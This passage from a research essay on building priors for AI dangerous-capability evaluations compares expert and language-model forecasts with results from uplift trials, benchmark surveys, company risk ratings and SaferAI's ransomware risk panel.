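That range is remarkably narrow after such a large surprise. It measures how closely the forecasters agreed, and each may have been much less certain than it suggests. Still, an analyst who used it as a prior would be relying heavily on a single trial of models from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and found that those models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a repeat could find a larger effect. The forecasters,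 who had been too optimistic about AI assistance in 2025, may have overcorrected.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also stated how different results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median would rise to 0.7%. These answers are more useful to evaluators, because writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

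### Programmers and AI tools

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the productivity trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on each one.

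The researchers asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the effect, and asked the programmers themselves before and after. They analysed the times with a regression on the logarithm of the time taken:

log(time) = α + β × (1 with AI allowed, 0 without) + δ × log(programmer's forecast of the time without AI).

The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so each forecast converts directly into a value of β.

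| | Change in task time with AI | Coefficient β |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | −0.49 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | −0.48 |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter | −0.27 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | −0.22 |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.17 |

An update on the work, METR (2026), gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the measured slowdown. The experts' average forecasts were of a speedup, about eight standard errors away from the result. Unlike the laboratory trial, this one was precise enough to distinguish accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones.

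Before the experts made their forecasts, the researchers sent them a description of the design, the AI tools and the software projects, much like a SHELF dossier. It gave an outdated figure of 25% for the share of programmers who had used Cursor, the main AI tool. The final figure was 44%, but knowing that more of them had used it would presumably have made the experts expect an even larger speed-up.

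The experts were also paid for accuracy, but the payment rule was flawed. They forecast the time without AI divided by the time with it, and could earn $50 × (1 − error²), or nothing if this was negative. About a third were offered a maximum of $100 instead. Suppose an expert thought it equally likely that AI made no difference, a ratio of 1, or made work three times as fast, a ratio of 3. Forecasting the average, 2, would earn nothing in either case, while forecasting 1 would earn $50 half the time. Becker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they chose the rule for simplicity. The flaw is unlikely to explain why two professions made nearly the same mistake. A more serious limitation is that each expert gave only a single number, so nobody can tell how surprised they should have been by the result.

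The programmers were much better at predicting how long each task would take. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since there was no slowdown on the tasks for which they had predicted the largest gains. But they misjudged the overall effect of AI, even after using it for months. The researchers put the programmers' predicted times into the regression as a measure of task difficulty, which made the estimate of β more precise without letting anyone's opinion of AI influence it. Experts' ratings of task difficulty could be used the same way in a safety evaluation, provided the ratings track what is difficult for AI models.

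### Later results from METR

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and programmers who knew their projects unusually well, and it may not have lasted. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more).

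METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. Experts' forecasts are harder to score when the people and tasks that AI helps most are increasingly missing from the data. An expert who predicted a large speed-up in late 2025 could have been right and still look overconfident. METR is now considering other designs, including shorter and more intensive trials.

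Asking people directly is easier, but their answers depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, even though METR had designed two of the questions to give roughly equivalent answers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff had adjusted their estimates because they knew about the first trial. That would be a rare sign that feedback improves this kind of judgement, but METR allows that they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

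### How much two trials can settle

Forecasts like these test experts more strictly than most seed questions do, because nobody could have looked up the answers. They can reveal that a prior is bad, and which part of it is bad, before anyone relies on it. The programmers predicted task times reasonably well but were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, which supports using separate seed questions for rates and for effects.

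Forecasts also add little to the cost of a trial. Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, says in an account published by METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti found the advance predictions a very useful reference point for interpreting the result. Without them, experts could have claimed afterwards that they had expected it all along.

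Two results are too few to establish how well calibrated experts are, however. Both panels overestimated the benefit of AI, but two unbiased panels would both do so a quarter of the time. The trials were not independent tests either, as both took place in the first eight months of 2025, when impressive benchmark scores may have raised both panels' expectations. Neither tested SHELF, since the forecasters had no facilitated discussion before they answered and were not asked to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe. Nobody knows whether a SHELF session would have corrected their optimism or strengthened it.

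Both trials measured people using AI, which is their biggest difference from an ordinary safety evaluation. Righetti points out that the results of such a trial reflect both what a model can do and how well people use it. In the laboratory, 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to them. Participants also gained access to GPT-5 on day 28, partway through the trial. A forecaster had to predict all of this, while an expert predicting a model's score on a fixed set of tasks needs to know much less about people.

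It would therefore be a mistake to discount every forecast about AI because of these two trials. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science, so part of the error may have little to do with AI. Parry and colleagues observe that AI models have been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks. Lowering experts' forecasts to correct for the optimism in the trials could make a dangerous-capability prior worse.

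## Forecasts of benchmark scores and official risk ratings

Forecasters have predicted far more benchmark scores than the results of randomised trials. But most published forecasts are not about one named model's pass rate under a fixed protocol, which is what a prior for a safety evaluation describes.

| What people forecast | Example | What affects it besides one model's ability |
|---|---|---|
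| Best score that anyone reports by a date | The top Cybench score by the end of 2025 | How many models come out, how hard each team tries, who publishes |
| A named model's pass rate under a fixed protocol | The 1 March checkpoint of Model X on 40 tasks | Tools, budget and grader, which the question fixes |
| A company's official risk rating | OpenAI rates a model "high" for biological risk | How the company defines the rating and whether it chooses to apply it |

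The difference between the best score and a model's true pass rate can be large even if nobody behaves strategically. Suppose five companies each run a model on the same 40 equally hard tasks, and every model has a true pass rate of 60%. By chance alone, the best of the five scores will average about 69%. An expert who predicts 69% is right about the best score but overestimates every model's true pass rate by nine percentage points.

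### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Few respondents were senior experts. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. The research group Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

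| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
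| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecast was nearly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was least accurate on Cybench, the closest of the five benchmarks to a dangerous-capability test, where it was 20 points too low.

About two in five respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so that row's interval figure may be out of date.) The overall figure looks much better than the record of the experts in Cooke's studies, but it doesn't show that individual respondents were calibrated. Overconfident people may have balanced out underconfident ones, and there were only five results. On a question about AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the intervals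 contained the answer.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and suggests two reasons for the miss. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. That reluctance is relevant to a forecast of the best reported score, but not to a pass rate that the testers will measure themselves. An analyst who used these forecasts as a prior for the pass rate would mix beliefs about publicity into an estimate of ability, making the model look safer than the forecasters thought it was.

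A third reason may be that the survey gave respondents too low a starting point. Binksmith and colleagues say they listed 35% as the best Cybench score because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise from 35% to 62%, or 1.11 on the log-odds scale. The same log-odds rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 71% and removed almost half of the error.

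The starting point may also explain why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, which Epoch AI finds slightly puzzling. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 71.7%, and some respondents reasoned from that figure. But Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because it was the best of five attempts and their question allowed only one. In both cases, the faulty number would have pushed forecasts in the direction of their actual error. A SHELF dossier can bias experts in the same way if it mixes scores measured under different protocols.

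Some of the accurate forecasts may have been partly luck. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the o3 announcement and around 10% too high after it, so the overall median was accurate partly because the two errors offset each other. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's, in which o3 scored no more than about 19%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. Some respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score, which a facilitator would probably have caught quickly.

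The organisers repeated the survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 25 January as the closing date, and no results appear to be out yet. The same post reports that three of the group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than occurred. An organiser who picked experts based on their Cybench forecasts might therefore simply be selecting people who always expect fast progress.

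### OpenAI's risk ratings

Under its original safety framework, OpenAI rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
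| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they could not resolve the biological and chemical question either, because the new framework tracks that risk differently. Epoch AI later listed the question as a yes, and writes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard of giving meaningful help to people with basic training.

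That decision makes a big difference to the forecasters' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. The median forecasts score 0.26 on all three resolved questions, about the same as answering 50% every time, and 0.14 if the disputed question is left out.

A company decides what a model's test scores mean and when to act on them, so a forecaster could have predicted the scores perfectly and still been wrong about all of these ratings. Forecasts of ratings may be useful to a regulator, but an analyst cannot convert them into a prior for a pass rate.

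### The virology test

Experts have also forecast AI performance on a specific dangerous-capability test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters predicted when AI would reach various capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute then worked with the nonprofit SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

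The experts greatly underestimated the model's test score, which is the dangerous direction for an error. A few months later in the same year, experts in the same fields overestimated the practical usefulness of AI models in the laboratory trial, expecting them to help beginners far more than they did.

The survey also allows a rough check on answers to hypothetical questions like those used to elicit correlations. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and said it would be 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. AI then matched that team, but when the institute surveyed forecasters about the laboratory trial later in 2025, their median estimate before seeing the trial's results was still 0.3%. This hints that people may not update as much as they say they will, though the evidence is weak because the two groups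 and the exact questions differed.

### Do forecasters usually aim too low?

The institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With a uniform prior, that result gives a 95% interval of 15% to 59% for the true rate, and even the low end is just above the median expert's forecast for 2026. In earlier work, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU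 and QuALITY benchmarks.

A forecast from spring 2026 became outdated almost as quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

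Underestimates like these get more attention partly because they come to light sooner. The best score so far can only go up, so a forecast can be proved too low at any time but too high only at the deadline. Some forecasts have been too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised that estimate to about 75%.

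The choice of panel greatly affects forecast accuracy. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey correctly expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls joining the institute's panel in August 2025 and forecasting 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most other panellists' forecasts. The best score passed 32% within months and reached 94% by September 2026. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, although the superforecasters had done better on the laboratory trial.

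Todd also blames the mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, which the log-odds scale helps to avoid. On that scale the rise is 0.71, the same as a rise from 10% to 18%. A facilitator could show experts this conversion before they predict a low pass rate.

### Google's alert thresholds

In 2024, Google DeepMind published forecasts for its own dangerous-capability tests. Those forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because AI models have changed so much since then. The company's later safety reports describe a different way of anticipating dangerous capabilities. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google compares test results with alert thresholds set well below the capability levels it considers critical. It aims to set each threshold so that a model below it is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular test.

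This still requires a forecast, because someone has to judge how much models could improve between tests. Suppose an evaluator sets an alert at a pass rate of 40% and considers 70% critical, a gap of 1.25 on the log-odds scale (Google's critical levels are not simple pass rates). The best Cybench score rose from 45% to 82% in about a year, a gain of 1.72. At that rate, a model would go from the alert level to the critical level in about nine months. Experts could help by giving a distribution for the improvement between two tests, which the evaluator could use to set the alert so that the chance of overshooting the critical level is, say, 5%.

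### Extrapolating the trend

An expert panel is worth convening only if it improves on a prior that an analyst could make from data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research and the research programme MATS, extrapolated benchmark scores to January 2026 in two steps. It used a straight line to predict the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. It then converted the predicted rating into a benchmark score with the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression. In a test on 38 older models, the method's typical error for the best models of the time was about 10 percentage points.

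| | Survey median | Extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, the curve from Pimpale and colleagues did slightly better than the median forecast of several hundred survey respondents. On each benchmark, both forecasts missed in the same direction, so averaging them would have gained almost nothing. Pimpale and colleagues published in March 2025, after the survey closed, but their method did not account for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra computation to think before they answer.

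People did much better on RE-Bench. The extrapolation for that benchmark relied on runs with little capability elicitation, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that it might be too low. Their 95% interval for when a model would reach a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro reached it by the end of 2025, a year ahead of their best guess but inside the interval. The wide interval fairly reflected the uncertainty, but it would be little help in planning an evaluation.

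The same work shows why a forecast of the best score is a poor prior for a particular run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools, while the best public system built on it solved 62.2%. An analyst who used the trend in best scores as a prior for a run with simple tools would be about 29 points too high, even for the same model.

### Priors from other results

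A new model usually has scores from other tests by the time a safety evaluation starts. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their method predicts the log-odds of each score as the sum of an overall level, a term for the model, a term for the benchmark, and two factors for how the model's strengths match the benchmark's demands. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. The median error was 4.8 points for 27 newly released models, when they used only five scores from each model and data from before its release.

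These errors are much smaller than the survey's error on Cybench, because the model already exists and other models have taken the same benchmark. But some are much larger than the median. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that public scores mix protocols, and that changing the test setup alone can move a score by more than five points.

GPT-5.5 also predicted hidden scores from the results of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5's training data covered the models' reputations or published scores. A human expert given the names could also draw on reputations or remembered scores.

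Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tested forecasts of a named system's accuracy made before any of its answers were graded, which is almost exactly what the prior needs. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated this accuracy from the system's name, a few facts about it and some sample questions. On 277 cases, its estimate was about as accurate as one based on four graded answers, though the 90% interval for that number ran from zero to ten. On 400 newer cases, the equivalent number was eight.

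In the same test, a system's average level on other benchmarks was worth no answers, because it does not show how hard the new benchmark is. Combined with other systems' results on the new benchmark, it was worth seven answers. This suggests running a few older models on a safety evaluation's tasks before assembling an expert panel.

Claude's estimates were much less useful for new systems. In a small pilot on 13 cases with systems released from June 2026, when its training data ended, the typical error was 30 points, compared with 32 for always guessing 50%. A safety evaluation usually concerns an unreleased model, which a language model may have read nothing about. Someone who has used that model for a week could know more, but that person often works for the developer.

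Shan and colleagues do rightly give the estimate little weight, which many elicited priors fail to do. They move it a quarter of the way towards 50% and then count it as four attempts. With this method, the doubtful expert's 10% on Zero Energy would have become 20%, and the estimated pass rate after 12 passes in 12 attempts would have been 80% instead of 44%.

### Using an older model's results

The simplest prior from data is the previous model's score on the same test. *Don't Pass@k* simulates this with eight imaginary models, each answering 30 questions. The simulation then updates every model and uses the old versions' results as a prior for ranking the new ones. The prior improved the rankings when there were only a few trials of the new versions. But when it contained as many as 16 trials of the old versions, it made the rankings worse once more new results came in.

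The simulated updates were also much milder than real ones. Each was as likely to make a model worse as better, and shifted its expected pass rate by at most about seven points. None resembled the jump from no passes to all passes on Zero Energy.

Old results also become less relevant when the tasks change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares evaluations of the same models on test material from different periods. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting the next month's score was more than twice as large when the evaluation was 12 months old as when it was 1 month old.

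An expert could improve on this kind of prior by judging how much better the new model is likely to be. Suppose an older model passed 12 of 40 tasks. The expert thinks that if the older model's long-run pass rate is 30%, the new model's rate is probably around 50%, with quartiles of 37% and 63%. The analyst converts this judgment into a shift in log-odds, with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and adds the uncertainty in the older model's rate. When tested, the new model passes 8 of 10 attempts.

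| Prior for the new model | Estimated pass rate after 8 passes in 10 |
|---|---|
| Older model's results, counted as if they were the new model's | 40% |
| Older model's results plus the expert's shift | 69% |
| Uniform | 75% |

The expert's answer lets the analyst use the older results without letting them outweigh the new ones. It is a single judgement about one change, and organisers could check it against the improvement between earlier generations of models on the same tasks. With several earlier generations, the analyst can estimate the usual shift and ask the expert only whether this release is likely to differ, and why. The AI Digest respondents who ignored past Cybench scores might have done better if they had started from the usual shift.

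On the hardest tests, every older model may have scored zero, which leaves no trend to start from and does not show whether any of them was close to passing. An expert can still state the probability of a sudden jump. Suppose the doubtful expert had given a 99% probability to Beta(2, 18) and a 1% probability to a jump after which the model would usually pass, represented by Beta(8, 2). After 12 passes in 12 on Zero Energy, the estimated pass rate would have been 91% instead of 44%. A facilitator can ask one extra question to find out whether an expert holds such a belief.

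## Expert panels on AI risk that have no outcome to check against

Anyone can check a forecast of a benchmark score once the result is out. Estimates of the harm an AI model could do are much harder to check, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks that succeed. Several groups have still asked expert panels for such estimates. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, ran the panel most like a SHELF session.

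### SaferAI's ransomware panel

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. SaferAI first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and then asked how better AI would change them.

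Human experts answered that question for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each factor, they saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities that an AI model has to detect, exploit or patch. For each task, they imagined that attackers could use an AI model that solved that task and everything easier, but nothing harder. Ten factors with five tasks each made 50 estimates per round.

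The panel followed the IDEA protocol, and the experts gave written reasons for their ranges and best guesses. Superforecasters then led an online discussion, and the experts estimated everything again. This process takes weeks or months, so SaferAI skipped any attack step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

SaferAI then had to turn the answers into distributions, a step that IDEA leaves open. Murray and colleagues treated the best guess as the mode (the most probable value), because people tend to give the mode when asked for a single number. They fitted a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, to each quantity. With a mode of m, its mean is

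(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If an expert's distribution for the number of attackers runs from 10 to 60 with a best guess (the mode) of 20, the mean is 25. Multiplying the best guesses therefore underestimates the total risk whenever the distributions have long upper tails. SaferAI instead ran a simulation that picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's distributions, so a pessimist's estimates are multiplied only with each other.

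### Where the experts disagreed

An expert who disagrees with everyone else has some reason to be less certain. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts allowed for disagreement and others hardly did.

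This measure does not test calibration, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, because the whole group could be wrong. If an evaluator had confidently predicted that GPT-6 Astra would solve Zero Energy while every colleague doubted it, that evaluator would have scored badly on this measure despite being right.

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. As the tasks got harder, their estimates of quantities moved further apart, but their estimates of probabilities did not. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far apart high estimates can be. Two experts who say 90% and 99% are only nine percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of 11.

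Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks.

The study shows that a structured panel on AI risk is feasible, since nine specialists completed two rounds of 50 estimates. However, it took months of work, and 34 experts did not take part. The panel's disagreements are useful because they identify the factors on which more evidence would help most. But nobody can say whether the experts were well calibrated, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

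### The score is the input

SaferAI's distributions cannot serve as priors for pass rates, even though they concern AI models and well-known benchmarks. SaferAI's experts took a benchmark score as given and estimated its consequences, whereas a prior for a safety evaluation has to describe the score before anyone knows it.

The two kinds of estimate do fit together. Suppose experts think that attackers would complete a certain step 60% of the time with an AI model that can solve the hardest Cybench task, and 35% of the time with one that cannot. If a second panel gives a new model a 30% chance of solving that task, the attackers' overall chance is

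0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 35% = 42.5%.

The evaluation will show whether the model can solve the task, but it will not test the 60% or the 35%. SaferAI's risk models already have an input for the second panel's answer, since the user can enter either a known score or a distribution over possible scores. However, the distribution would have to be over the hardest task the model can solve, not its pass rate. Converting between the two takes some approximation because AI models don't all solve tasks in the same order.

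Taking the score as given lets the analyst look up the estimates for a harder task when a better model comes out, without reconvening the panel. This works until models can solve the whole benchmark.

It also assumes that the benchmark is relevant. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about these risk models, a member of the team calls the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" and says that some experts doubted whether a given task had much to do with the step they were judging. A critic there suggests describing the AI model to experts in detail and asking them directly about the attacker's chance of success. That would avoid the assumption, but the experts would have to make new estimates for each new model.

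Other panels also have no outcome to check against. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, respondents estimated how the risk of an epidemic would change if AI matched a team of virologists. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters to estimate how better AI would affect attacks like WannaCry, a worm that destroyed data around the world. Jackson and colleagues think AI risk modelling increasingly uses expert elicitation partly to make up for evaluations that don't measure what the risk models need.

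### Language models in place of experts

A panel of nine human experts covered only one of SaferAI's nine risk models, the one on ransomware. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They also ran Claude on the ransomware model to compare its answers with the panel's.

Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If three factors are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times Claude's.

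Claude's answers were also less consistent than the human experts'. Its estimates of how much an AI model would help were sometimes lower for a model that could solve a harder task, even though that model could by definition solve all the easier ones too. The experts avoided this inconsistency, perhaps because they saw all five tasks side by side.

In two of the nine risk models, Claude's estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful overall. Claude's stated reason was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop came from the narrowness of its ranges. For example, if the baseline for some quantity runs from 10 to 200 with a mode of 20, the mean is 48. If Claude raises the mode to 22 but gives a range of only 15 to 30, the mean drops to 22. A model standing in for an expert can therefore lower the estimated risk by leaving out the upper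 tail, even when it raises the most likely value.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's study. Each language model played five experts and a mediator, who summarised the first-round answers before the second round. The table gives the median estimates for the most capable AI model that the panels considered.

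| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives a rough total of 12,000 attacks a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Claude Opus 4.1. In SaferAI's own comparison, another Claude model had estimated lower quantities than the human panel. An analyst therefore cannot correct for language models' bias with a fixed adjustment, even for models from the same company.

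Five personas also can't be treated as five separate experts, because their estimates depended more on the language model than on the persona. In the first round, different personas on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

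The mediator's summary also made the estimates worse on one question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question about the average ransom was unclear about whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each language model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The mediator then told the Claude panel that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, and the only persona that had read the question as the humans did cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Every persona then started within 6% of $550,000.

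Few organisers could reconvene nine specialists to fix one ambiguous sentence. A trial run with a language model could expose badly worded questions before the human panel meets, even if nobody trusts the resulting numbers. Repeating the whole ransomware study took about 11 minutes with either GPT-5.1 or Claude, and cost $11 and $76 respectively.

### Simulated panels that predict scores

Lorenz and Fritz also ran a test that asked for a prediction of the score itself, as a prior for a pass rate must provide. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a benchmark, showed a panel of five personas the other agents' results and descriptions, and asked for the missing figure. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on BountyBench, Cybench and a larger benchmark called CyberGym. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

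Memory explains little of this. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without showing any other results, the errors rose to 19 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Claude. The predictions depended heavily on the agents' names, however. Without them, the predictions on Cybench and CyberGym had correlations slightly below zero with the actual scores.

Errors this small would justify giving a prediction of 30% the same weight as about 50 attempts, but there are good reasons to give a prediction for a new model much less. The panels saw the results of newer agents as well as older ones, so they could often place the hidden agent between two others. One persona put GPT-4o at about 30% because it should fall between o3-mini and a later Claude model. Before a safety evaluation of a new model, there are no newer agents to compare it with. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came where the hidden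 agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see, which is often the case for frontier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's statistical method, which predicts a new model's scores from its results on other benchmarks, is also harder to beat than a simple average.

Lorenz and Fritz describe the estimates as well calibrated in the sense that, for example, agents succeeded on about 30% of tasks when the panels predicted success rates of around 30%. A prior also requires a suitable width, which this kind of calibration does not measure. The panels' ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The personas had not attached a probability to these ranges, so an analyst would have to work out the width of the prior from past errors.

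Newer or more resource-intensive methods may not fix this. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that larger language models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning effort did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration. Web search made the accurate models worse and helped the others a little.

### Priors for coefficients

Language models can also supply priors for regression coefficients. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025; first released in 2024) prompts a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient, using 100 rewordings of the same task description, and combines the 100 resulting normal distributions into one prior.

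They compared these priors with a default of Normal(0, 1) on one artificial dataset and five medical ones. The most convincing test used private data that the language models could not have seen, covering 371 days on which clinicians had recorded whether a person with dementia had a urinary tract infection. With the language models' priors, the regression reached the same accuracy more than six months earlier in the data collection than with the default. Experts could also add their knowledge to the prompt in plain words. For example, telling the models that people with an infection use the bathroom more moved the prior for the bathroom-use coefficient upwards.

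The 100 rewordings show how much the answer depends on the wording, but they are a limited measure of uncertainty because a language model that has learned something false may give the same false answer to all of them.

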